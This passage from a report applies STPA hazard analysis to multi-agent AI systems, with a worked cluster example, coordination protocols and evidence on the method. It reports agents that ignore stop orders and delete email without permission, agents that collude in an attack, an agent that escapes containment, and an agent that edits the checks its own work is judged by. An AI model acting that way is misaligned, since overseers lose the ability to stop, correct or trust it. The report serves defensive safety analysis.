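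Limiting the number of revisions could worsen the third problem, because the drones would fly on older plans. Johnson and colleagues require that the stream of revisions never prevent the operator from giving input. They do not say who must check that a command is still appropriate between its approval and its execution. On the cluster, that period runs from the release manager's decision until users reach the canary.

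The full analysis found 130 scenarios and produced 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. The paper is based on a longer master's thesis, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2021). The model is abstract, so the scenarios are possibilities for designers to investigate, not events observed in a real fleet.

### A landing that the software keeps aborting

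An operator can also withhold an override because the available information suggests nothing is wrong. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, includes an example that Thomas based on the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that can land on an aircraft carrier. Its software may abort a landing, and a remote operator can override the software with a "force landing" command. If fuel is low, aborting the landing is an unsafe control action, and so is withholding the override.

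| | Aircraft's software | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the wind | The aircraft is slipping sideways through the air at altitude | A report says that the crosswind at the landing site is acceptable |
| Belief | The crosswind is too strong to land | The aircraft is about to land |
| Unsafe control action | Aborts the landing | Withholds "force landing" |

The software had no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it used the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude instead. It was programmed to abort immediately if the crosswind was too strong, without waiting for a reading closer to the surface. The operator knew that fuel was low, but the abort came without warning because the aircraft sent no crosswind reading, which the designers had considered redundant.

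The operator would then naturally request another landing. The software applies the same rule and aborts again, while the fuel level keeps falling. The operator may realise too late that only an override will work.

Adding the software's crosswind estimate to the operator's display would reveal the disagreement before the abort. The operator already had a better report from the landing site, but also needed the software's estimate to predict what the software would do. An analyst who considered each controller separately could easily miss this and agree with the designers that the reading was redundant.

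Likewise, a report that geo is healthy would not help the release manager anticipate a release to a faulty canary. He also needs to know which image the release agent treats as the good one.

### Stop commands and handovers

People often rely on a stop command as the final safeguard, so its failure can be especially serious. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting messages without asking.

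Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was operating. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, also describes repeated attempts to stop the agent remotely. The accounts differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the headline of AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only a reported attempt to delete them. All the accounts are based on Yue's own posts, so they are good evidence of what she experienced but weaker evidence of what happened inside the software.

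Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the deletions to compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a language model's input with a shorter summary when the input grows too long. Yue's instruction to wait apparently disappeared during compaction. An agent's process model can therefore lose a correct entry as well as keep an outdated one. A larger inbox makes compaction more likely, so weeks of success on a small inbox gave Yue little evidence about this fault.

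The lost instruction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored the later orders to stop. A stop order can fail at several points, as these invented examples from the cluster illustrate.

| What happens to the stop | Example on the cluster | What the engineer may believe |
|---|---|---|
| It does not reach every controller | The repair agent stops, but its helpers continue | All repairs have stopped |
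| It arrives, but the agent does not follow it | The release agent treats a later approval as permission to resume | The freeze is in force |
| The agent follows it, but an earlier tool call continues | The model requests nothing new while a script goes on changing images | The cluster will not change any more |
| It works, but another controller has already acted | The release agent stops after users have reached the faulty canary | The freeze prevented the release |

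In the last case, the freeze can make matters worse if it also stops the repair agent, because the canary then stays faulty while users are on it.

A message that tells the model to stop works only if the model complies. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, such a message does little if the agent can still use its tools. The article recommends a drill to check that agents lose access and stop all activity, including when they work as a team. It refers to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. An analyst who modeled those agents as unconnected would have tested the wrong control structure.

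A successful stop can still take a long time. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training environment meant to contain it. The 2.5 hours could include the time to notice the agent, decide what to do and carry out the stop. An analyst needs to measure these times separately, because a faster shutdown mechanism would not help much if most of the delay came before anyone noticed the agent.

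After a stop, somebody has to take over. Bowers and Thomas also describe an STPA that Bowers's test squadron used to prepare for flights in which neural networks would control the XQ-58A, a large unmanned aircraft. If a person or a safety mechanism disabled the networks, another program levelled the aircraft, held its speed and then gave control to the remote pilot. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the networks were not flying the aircraft, so Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication of the networks' status.

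The team also found that it could test the automatic cut-off only by flying the aircraft to its real safety limits, because the altitude and speed that triggered it were hard to change. A company that can test a freeze only on its live cluster faces a similar problem.

A pilot in steady, level flight has a little time to understand the situation. The engineer may not have that time if her freeze interrupts the repair agent partway through a repair. She needs to know that the agent has stopped, which changes it completed, and which were still in progress.

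### How supervisors form beliefs about automation

Ordinary STPA can show that a supervisor had a wrong process model, but it is of limited help in explaining how a sensible person came to have one. *Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 master's thesis at MIT, adds a procedure for finding out why an unsafe action could look appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the procedure to the pilots' control of pitch in the Air France 447 accident.

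The procedure divides a person's process model into beliefs about the state of the process, its behaviour and its environment. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint project of General Motors and MIT, applies it to a car that parks itself. The unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the car's computer fails to react to an obstacle during parking.

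The analyst starts with the driver's beliefs. The driver may think the parking system is on when it is off (state), that it will brake by itself (behaviour), or that nothing is in the way (environment). A driver who knows there may be an obstacle may be more likely to look in the mirror than one who is sure there is none.

Next, the analyst works out how each wrong belief arose. The system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the signal and misunderstood it. The car may have ignored an earlier command. A driver whose car has always braked in time will expect it to do so again, and Yue's weeks with the test inbox could have had the same effect.

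Finally, the analyst assumes that the driver's beliefs about the situation are correct and looks for other reasons the driver might not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for the computer to react. Better feedback about the obstacle would not help in any of these cases.

Green and colleagues compared four designs, each of which automated more of the task than the one before.

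| What the parking system does | Driver's unsafe control actions | Computer's unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 |
| Also brakes | 41 | 13 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 |
| Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 |

Automation added possible computer errors but hardly changed the number of possible driver errors. This suggests that moving a task to a computer leaves the supervisor with new ways to act unsafely, such as intervening too late. The most automated design isn't necessarily the most dangerous, because these figures only count possible errors.

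The procedure has had some use outside MIT. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020), a University of Stuttgart thesis, applies it to the safety pilot of a German Aerospace Center aircraft and derives recommendations for design, operation and training.

Supervisors also work under conditions that other people set. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extends France's work to managers and organisations, with prompts for analysts who have little training in human factors. In one of its examples, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. The nurse was covering for several departments in a badly understaffed unit. The drug cabinet had gone through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but the conditions in which the nurse used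 the cabinet had received less attention. On the cluster, whoever decides how many releases a manager must approve each day is also a controller.

### Four unsafe commands by the engineer and the release manager

An analyst can apply France's procedure to the worked example, which has the same two hazards as before. In C-1, a faulty image is available to users or the next release. In C-2, a deployment is changed while an engineer is working on it. The causes are invented.

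| Unsafe control action | Wrong belief and how it could arise | Reason that could apply even with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer does not order "freeze changes" while she is testing geo by hand and the agents can change it [C-2] | She thinks an earlier freeze is still in force, because she missed the notice that the release manager had lifted it | She thinks a freeze would also lock her out |
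| The engineer orders "freeze changes" while the canary has a faulty image and is open to the next release [C-1] | She thinks the repair is complete, because the repair agent reported success and its earlier reports were right | She has to protect geo and has no command that freezes only one deployment |
| The release manager approves the release while the canary has a faulty image [C-1] | He thinks the canary matches geo, because his screen shows only geo's image | He approves in advance and expects the repair to finish before the release starts |
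| The release manager withholds approval from a release that would replace a faulty version already in use [C-1] | He thinks the release can wait, because the fault appeared after the request and nothing marked it as urgent | The release agent keeps revising its proposal, so he keeps starting his review again |

The last column often points to a different remedy from the middle one. Displaying the canary's image more clearly could correct the release manager's belief that it matches geo, but would not stop him from approving in advance. Labelling a release urgent would not give him time to review it if the proposal changed every minute. A more accurate repair report would still leave the engineer without a command to freeze a single deployment.

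The second and third rows can also occur together. The engineer's freeze stops the repair agent from fixing the canary, and the release manager's approval is an order for the release agent to send users to it. The canary stays faulty either way, but users reach it only if the release agent follows the approval instead of the freeze. With the models in WHOWINS, which order the agent follows could depend on whether the two arrived in the same message.

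## From unsafe combinations to design rules

Once analysts know how an unsafe combination could arise, they write a safety constraint that rules it out and choose a mechanism to enforce that constraint.

For a single controller, turning unsafe combinations into design rules is almost mechanical, as it was for the train doors. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) also gives sentence patterns for timing. A command that could come too late gets a deadline, and one that could last too long gets a time by which it must stop.

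An unsafe combination of commands is harder to invert into a design rule than a single unsafe command. The opposite of "the repair agent sets an image and the engineer orders a freeze" is that at least one of them does not, which leaves open which one. Somebody has to choose, and the choice decides who is responsible. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) lists other solutions alongside new requirements, including changes to commands, feedback and responsibilities. Thomas looks for solutions while the scenarios are still broad and adds detail only where he finds none, which should help with the long lists that these methods produce.

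### Three findings from the cluster

The table turns three unsafe combinations from the worked example into design rules. As before, C-1 is a faulty image that is available to users or the next release, and C-2 is a change to a deployment while an engineer is working on it. The time limits are invented.

| Unsafe combination | Safety constraint | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the repair agent nor the engineer sets the canary's image when it is faulty [C-1] | The repair agent must correct every copy of a deployment within five minutes of repairing the original, unless an engineer is working on the copy | A program compares copies with originals every minute, sends the repair agent a task for each mismatch, and alerts the engineer after five minutes |
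| The release agent starts "create canary" before the repair agent ends "set image", when geo's image is faulty and the repair has already started [C-1] | No release may send users to a canary whose image is on the faulty list or differs from geo's | The release software compares the images immediately before it sends users to the canary, and refuses if the check fails |
| The engineer starts "freeze changes" before the repair agent ends "set image", when she is working on one of the deployments and the repair continues [C-2] | No agent or helper may change a deployment once the engineer has confirmation of a freeze | A gateway that handles all tool calls refuses new changes, stops or waits for those in progress, and only then confirms the freeze |

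In the first row, the engineer could have been made responsible instead, but she may be busy with another fault. The constraint requires a command, so a gateway cannot enforce it by refusing calls. Noticing that the command has not been issued takes a clock and a second person.

The second constraint refers only to images, although the unsafe combination is about timing. It requires a check of the result because forbidding every overlap would make the agents wait needlessly. But the software must block changes to both images between the comparison and the release, or it can act on an outdated check, as the slow Enactor did at AWS.

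In the third row, the engineer may wait a few seconds for confirmation, but once it arrives she knows that no earlier tool call is still changing the deployment.

None of the three mechanisms depends on a language model following an instruction. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue for the same separation in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. In their example, a user books a medical appointment at the time of a work meeting, and a calendar agent moves the meeting but emails colleagues the reason. Using steps adapted from STPA, they derive the requirement that notifications contain only essential details, and then a rule that software can check: no email may include data that should be kept private from its recipient.

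In this design, software outside the agent intercepts every tool call. It blocks forbidden calls, enforces required ones, allows safe ones and asks the user about the rest. People who get too many requests stop reading them, so the software doesn't ask about every call, even though that would be simpler.

Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a formal modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule events and notify people. This checked only the logic, since the software that would enforce the rules on real agents is still planned. The example also has only one agent. One rule requires an email to each attendee directly after every change to an event, and with two agents somebody would have to decide whether the other agent's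 call may come between these steps.

### Ownership, priority and handover

Giving each resource one owner is a popular remedy, and some coding tools already tell their agents to work on separate sets of files. This would not have prevented the bad canary, because partitioning restricts writes, as Lyu and colleagues put it, and the fault was in the reads. The company also has to know in advance what each agent will change, but the repair agent discovers this as it works. Ownership is more useful against gaps, because it settles who has to act.

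Another common rule gives human commands priority. This settles a dispute between the engineer and the repair agent, but not one between the engineer and the release manager. It works better to rank the commands themselves, so that a freeze outranks an approval no matter who issues them. The gateway should apply the ranking, because models don't reliably follow a written priority rule. A freeze can still leave a faulty canary in place, so it also needs the release check from the second row of the table.

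TCAS had a priority rule too. According to Leveson and Thomas, its designers assumed that pilots would always follow TCAS over air traffic control and that the copilot would report the TCAS order by radio. The rule was clear enough to them, but it depended on training and radio calls they did not control.

Lyu and colleagues describe two existing practices for handovers between agents. The receiving agent either inherits the full context or starts with an empty one and reads everything again. If it inherits the context, it can see why earlier decisions were made, but a third controller may have since changed some of the values. Starting empty gives it current values, but it loses knowledge such as "this image is faulty". It seems sensible to pass on the reasons for earlier decisions and have the receiving agent reread the values. A freeze must also always have a named owner, so at a shift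 change the outgoing engineer should remain responsible until the incoming engineer accepts. If nobody accepts, the repair agent stays frozen and an alarm has to go to someone else.

### Separate copies, merged later

Agents can also work on separate copies that somebody merges at the end. In an example from the position paper by Yang and colleagues, one agent writes a file that uses the function `f_A` while another renames that function in a different file. Each change is correct on its own, but the merged program no longer works. A line-by-line merge would report no conflict because the changes are in different files.

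Running tests after the merge would probably catch this. Subtler conflicts are harder to catch, because a reviewer, human or AI, has to work out from the code alone what each agent intended. Some data structures merge automatically, but only if the order of the changes does not matter, as when two agents each add to a counter.

A more basic problem with the cluster is that a company can copy its configuration files but cannot copy the live cluster with its users and merge the two an hour later.

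### Locks and validation before commit

Databases had to handle simultaneous changes long before AI agents did, and two standard database protocols guarantee a serializable result. Both treat a piece of work as a transaction, which ends when it "commits", making its changes final.

Under two-phase locking (2PL), a transaction does the following:

1. It takes a shared lock on everything it reads. Others may read the same thing but not change it.
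2. It takes an exclusive lock on everything it writes. Others may neither read nor change it.
3. It keeps all its locks until it commits.

If two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds, neither can continue. The system resolves this deadlock by choosing one of the transactions, undoing its changes and restarting it.

Lyu and colleagues reran the canary case under 2PL. Both agents began by reading widely, so both held many shared locks. The release agent could not create the canary, because the repair agent had locked the list of deployments by reading it. The repair agent could not change geo, because the release agent had read geo's image. The system broke the deadlock after about 16 seconds by restarting the release agent, which had to wait again until the repair finished. The canary ended up on the good image, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents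 took turns.

Optimistic concurrency control (OCC) uses no locks:

1. The transaction reads freely, and the system records what it read.
2. It writes to a private buffer that nobody else can see.
3. Before it commits, the system checks whether anyone has changed what it read. If not, its changes take effect. Otherwise it discards everything and starts again.

In the canary case, the release agent had surveyed the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs invalidated something it had read. It threw away about 32 seconds of work and started over, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

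Restarting a database transaction takes milliseconds, but restarting an agent takes minutes of inference. A live cluster also has no private buffer, so a new deployment exists as soon as the agent creates it, and there is no general way to undo a change. To test two-phase locking (2PL), Lyu and colleagues had to add the undo operations from their own system, CoAgent.

### How MTPO works

CoAgent is software that sits between the agents and their tools. Its protocol, MTPO (Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order), relies on a language model's ability to judge whether a change matters to its task and repair only the affected part, which a database transaction cannot do.

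1. **Rank.** CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The final result must match a run in which the agents took turns in that order.
2. **Read.** An agent sees changes by lower-ranked agents but not by higher-ranked ones, as if the latter had not started yet. CoAgent keeps old versions or records earlier outputs to make this possible.
3. **Write.** Changes take effect immediately. If a lower-ranked agent changes an object after a higher-ranked one has, CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked change, applies the late one and restores the order. If the higher-ranked agent had simply overwritten the old value, CoAgent only records the late change, because the overwrite would have replaced it anyway.
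4. **Notify.** If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, CoAgent adds a notification with the new value to the latter's context before its next step.
5. **Repair.** The notified agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value. If so, it redoes the affected actions; if not, it carries on.

In CoAgent, each tool that writes has one part that saves what an undo would need, one that makes the change and one that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the contents. Some actions, such as a payment or an email to a customer, can't be reversed, so CoAgent delays them until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

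The fixed ranks prevent agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both equal 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each receives notifications of the other's changes, both values go to 4, then 2, then 1, and the agents never finish. Under MTPO, only the higher-ranked agent receives notifications. The lower-ranked agent sets *x* to 4. The higher-ranked agent is notified of the change, sets *y* to 2 and stops.

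In the canary case, the repair agent had the lower rank. It changed geo's image at 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent notified the release agent. The release agent read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and fixed it with one command 6.4 seconds after the repair. The run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the uncoordinated run that left the canary faulty.

### Ten pairs of tasks

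Lyu and colleagues also tested 2PL and OCC on their ten conflicting pairs of tasks. The table compares each arrangement's average results with those of agents taking turns. Token cost is the cost of the text that the models read and write.

| Arrangement | Correct results | Speed | Deadlocks or aborts per run | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% of runs | About 1.5× | None | About the same |
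| 2PL | Far better than without coordination | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks | Substantially higher |
| OCC | Far better than without coordination | 0.93× | 0.95 aborts | 1.83× |
| MTPO | About 5 points below taking turns | 1.4× | None, by design | 1.15× |

A company using 2PL or OCC would pay to run several agents at once but finish about as fast as if it ran them one at a time. MTPO kept most of the speedup from running agents in parallel. But the test pairs were chosen to clash, which is the worst case for protocols that restart agents. On ordinary work with few conflicts, OCC would rarely abort and the speed gap would probably be smaller. Each run also had only two agents, so it is unclear how the notifications would add up with thirty.

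The errors under MTPO occurred in 5 of the 100 runs, when an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which is likely but untested. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notification, it would have a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in a task with 20 notifications.

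### What the guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that MTPO gives a serializable result under three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, and every order of taking turns gives each agent a suitable starting point.
- Every action goes through a registered tool that declares what it reads and writes, and agents deal with notifications before they act again.
- A notified agent correctly identifies what the change affects and repairs exactly that.

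The five misjudged notifications violate the third assumption. On the worked example's cluster, the engineer violates the second whenever she logs in and types a command, because CoAgent doesn't detect the change and notifies nobody. The company would have to route her commands through CoAgent too, and keep it fast enough that she still uses it in an emergency.

Agents that use a command line present a similar difficulty, since one line can read and change almost anything. In CoAgent, a separate agent called the ToolSmith builds declared tools. It may inspect the cluster but not change it. In a trial with 71 maintenance tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools, and all 12 that make changes had a working undo. The agent using the tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line. Evidently, restricting an agent to declared tools need not make it less capable. But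 if the ToolSmith overlooks something that a tool changes, the protocol will not account for it.

### Serializable but unsafe

A guarantee of serializability would make the analyst's work much easier. Two agents that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, but only two of those have one agent finish before the other starts. The analyst would need to check only the final states of those two orders, either of which may still be hazardous.

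A shared limit on compensation is one example. If two service agents each pay a customer €60 and the limit is €100, the total exceeds the limit whichever agent pays first. A protocol that makes simultaneous work equivalent to taking turns will not prevent this, and Lyu and colleagues' first assumption excludes such cases by treating them as specification errors. The total needs its own constraint, which the payment software can enforce.

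A freeze fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the repair agent starts work at 10:00, the engineer orders a freeze at 10:02, and the agent keeps changing images until 10:10. The final state is the same as if the freeze had come after the repair finished, so the run is serializable, even though the engineer's order had no effect for eight minutes. Yang and colleagues also list a stronger property, strict serializability, but it preserves the real order only of operations that do not overlap. The repair and the freeze overlap, so strict serializability allows this run too.

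MTPO would not help either if the freeze were handled as another transaction. The freeze would start after the agents and so presumably get the last rank, and because notifications travel only from lower ranks to higher ones, nobody would be notified. If the freeze got the first rank instead, the agents would be notified, but their earlier changes might then count as violations, and undoing them would alter the deployment while the engineer was examining it. A stop order therefore has to stay outside the ordering, as the gateway in the third row of the conversion table does.

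Three other kinds of hazard need their own constraints. If no agent is assigned to repair the canary, no order of turns will include the repair, so someone must be assigned to it. An urgent command may come too late even in a serializable run, because serializability sets no deadlines, and under 2PL the command may be waiting for a lock. MTPO guarantees the correct state only after all the agents have finished and dealt with their notifications. For 6.4 seconds after geo's repair, the canary still had the bad image. A release in that interval would have reached users and caused errors that could not be undone.

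### Monitoring the assumptions

Each of these rules depends on assumptions that can stop being true after the analysis. Leveson and Thomas point to Überlingen, where the assumptions about night staffing and TCAS training had been false for some time before the collision. Nobody had checked whether pilots followed TCAS when orders conflicted, and routine checks of such assumptions might have given a warning.

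Leveson and Thomas recommend recording each critical assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it proves false. The company can protect an assumption through the design ("shaping actions"), prepare for its failure ("hedging actions"), and name events that trigger a new check ("signposts"). One critical assumption on the cluster is that every change passes through the gateway.

| Measure | Example on the cluster |
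|---|---|
| Shaping action | Only the gateway holds credentials that can change a deployment |
| Hedging action | If the cluster's log shows a change that bypassed the gateway, releases stop automatically |
| Signpost | An agent moves to a new model or gains the ability to start helpers |
| Regular check | Each week, somebody compares the cluster's permissions with the authority table |

The misjudgement rate for notifications also belongs on the list, since it was measured on one model and could change with the next model. Leveson and Thomas advise writing the response to a warning in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. For the same reason, they suggest that monitoring may belong with an organisation independent of the project's managers.

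An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 reached similar conclusions about systems with several agents. Its consensus report had more than 100 contributors, including AI developers, government institutes and universities, from 13 countries. The report recommends that developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and analyse how errors could spread, accumulate or arise from shared components. It also recommends that deployers stay within those rules and test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

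The contributors also ask that stop controls work outside the agent's reasoning, that monitoring not rely on the agent's own reports, and that whoever controls an agent's environment be able to reverse the agent's effects. These requests match the mechanisms above. The contributors describe the practices for multi-agent systems as among the least mature and still a matter of research. To follow the advice on testing, a deployer has to decide which interactions to test, and a table of unsafe combinations is one way to list them.

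## What comparisons and trials show about the method

Most of the applications of STPA's extensions lacked a fair comparison, in which separate teams analyse the same system with different methods. There is better evidence for ordinary STPA.

### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 engineering students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or TCAS. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software. They did not know the hypotheses.

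| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant for every pair of methods, and STPA took significantly longer than the other two. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

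In the first row, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divide each method's count by the total for all three methods. They call this "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find, but nobody had a complete list of the correct requirements. The three averages add up to 100%, so either no two methods ever found the same requirement or, more plausibly, shared findings were counted more than once. The row therefore compares the lengths of the three lists and can't show how many requirements each method missed.

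The second row is more informative about gaps. STPA covered 70% of the types, which suggests that the older methods found some kinds of requirement that it missed. This counts against Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, at least when beginners use it. The classification of types drew partly on Leveson's list of control flaws, so it is unlikely to have put STPA at a disadvantage.

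STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA but produced about a third more requirements, so it yielded slightly more requirements per hour. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with extra time.

The experiment compared only nine lists, three for each method, because each group wrote one joint list. It counted requirements without weighing their importance. Each task centred on a single software controller, so the results don't show how well any of the methods handles several at once.

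### Regulators try STPA on real aircraft systems

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial with professionals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the trial, and the panel included specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators (EASA and ANAC), the United Nations aviation agency (ICAO) and NASA. The panel was small, at about 20 people, though the report's figure may cover only the FAA's members.

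The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with safety problems that had appeared in service and that neither team had known about. This design avoids much of the hindsight in accounts of the Mars lander or the AWS outage. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, but don't say how many flaws the participants found, how many they missed or how many false alarms they raised. Whoever chose the systems presumably knew what had gone wrong with them, and may have picked cases that suited STPA.

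Most of the published results are survey answers. More than two-thirds of respondents agreed on every question, and all participants thought STPA was better than current practice at revealing assumptions about people and automation. Most also thought it would catch the flaws behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably, although they already knew what those flaws were. The participants recommended pilot projects, official guidance and more training, and some wanted regulators to require STPA. These are the specialists' opinions, not the positions of their agencies. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors, so neither was neutral.

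An older case in the same report is more persuasive. In 2014, Rolls-Royce presented an STPA of an engine control system that had already passed the standard safety process and flown for two years. The analysis found one common cause that could produce a catastrophic failure, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Other aircraft had control systems with the same intended functions, which the FAA had approved without an STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt report that such systems later shut down both engines in service on two occasions, in exactly the way the STPA had predicted.

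This match cannot be due to hindsight, but the account relies on Thomas's own work. A list of some 30 causes also has a fair chance of including the one that occurs. It would help to know how many of the other listed causes never led to trouble.

### Who publishes the case studies

Many of the published trials of STPA come from people who developed or teach it. Thomas and Van Houdt partly address this possible bias by listing 60 evaluations and uses in aviation, including some by Boeing and Embraer, manufacturers with no obvious reason to overstate its benefits. Embraer ran STPA alongside standard methods on an aircraft's smoke control system and found additional accident scenarios that involved interactions between components.

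However, most of the entries refer to talks at the annual STAMP workshops, and a company that tried STPA and found nothing new would have little reason to give a talk there. The regulators' specialists also described an opposite bias, in which a company that discovers a new weakness with STPA has little reason to tell the authorities because the news could delay certification. The published record may therefore leave out successes as well as failures.

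### A coding agent analysed from public documents

There is much less evidence on AI agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied STPA and two related methods to a frontier laboratory's coding agent. The study modelled a generic developer using published safety frameworks, reports on AI models and legislation.

One of the added methods is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming presented in 2015 for systems still at the concept stage. The analyst takes a document that describes how the system is meant to work and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI developers don't publish such a document, so the researchers compiled one.

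STECA produced about 50 findings. Four duties had no named owner in the public record, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict the agent. The sources described sandboxes and access limits, but not who updates the rules behind them. They also identified who could expand the agent's deployment, but not who could reduce it. The laboratories may well have assigned these duties internally, but an outsider cannot tell.

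For the STPA, the researchers drew three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team may have to wait for an internal decision, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. The public sources describe monitoring with a 30-minute delay, and a coding agent can change a lot in that time.

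The third method is Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst divides the work into linked functions, such as writing code and reviewing it, and considers how ordinary variation in several of them could combine into a dangerous result even if no function fails. The researchers found four such patterns. The cluster examples in the last column are invented.

| Pattern | What happens in the laboratory | Example on the cluster |
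|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Under pressure to work faster, people relax permissions, monitoring and reviews at the same time | The engineer grants the agents more exceptions while the release manager checks fewer canaries |
| Model swap | The agent gets a new model overnight, but the monitoring still fits the old one | The repair agent's new model starts helpers, and no alarm watches for them |
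| Codebase saturation | The agent's own code and tests become the standard for judging its later work | The repair agent edits the list of good images that the release check relies on |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and looks for confirmation of it in the code | The release manager reads "all affected deployments repaired" before he looks at the canary |

FRAM directs an analyst's attention to slow changes that are each reasonable on their own. STPA could cover some of these, since a monitor that no longer fits the agent has a wrong process model, but an analyst who works through one command at a time could easily miss them.

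Public information was enough to draw a plausible control structure and identify hazards, though the researchers had worried it would be too sparse for any of the methods. It was not enough to establish whether the hazards occur in practice. FRAM in particular relies on observing how people work, and only the laboratory knows how quickly alerts lead to action, how many exceptions have accumulated or how many changes each reviewer handles. The researchers propose that companies publish summary figures and give auditors the full data in confidence.

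They also argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems. The argument is convincing for some of the problems, since no test of a model can show who has the authority to pause it. But no other team analysed the same laboratory with a different method, so the study provides little evidence on whether STPA finds more problems than other methods.

### Several controllers and loss of control

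*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. It lists how AI could undermine each part of a control loop. For example, the supervisor may underestimate what the AI can do, or the AI may act faster than the supervisor can respond.

Their detailed analysis covers one human controller in charge of a process that contains AI. They sketch arrangements in which control systems sit above or beside each other, but leave the interactions between AI agents to future work. Their discussion of who makes the rules is the part most relevant to systems with several controllers. Companies and governments may all be able to set a limit on an AI system, but each may think this is someone else's job, or they may disagree on the limit. The faulty canary had the same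 kind of gap on a much smaller scale.

Barrett and colleagues also cite work by Mylius, who applied STPA to a coding agent that might insert backdoors and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. That study, their own and the frontier-laboratory study do not use STPA-Teaming or STPA-Coordination, the extensions for several controllers. Earlier applications of the extensions covered aircraft, missiles, spacecraft and drones. None of these studies applies either extension to language-model agents, though others may have, so for now the case for using them on AI agents rests mainly on analogy. The cluster example doesn't change this, because it started from a clash that Lyu and colleagues had already found.

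### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Two competent analysts can draw different control structures for the same system, and every later step depends on that drawing. The researchers who analysed the coding agent accept this and describe their results as "one defensible application of each method". They argue that STPA, STECA and FRAM make the analyst's judgements visible, so others can check them. This helps reviewers catch a doubtful entry in a table more than it helps them notice a controller that the analyst never drew.

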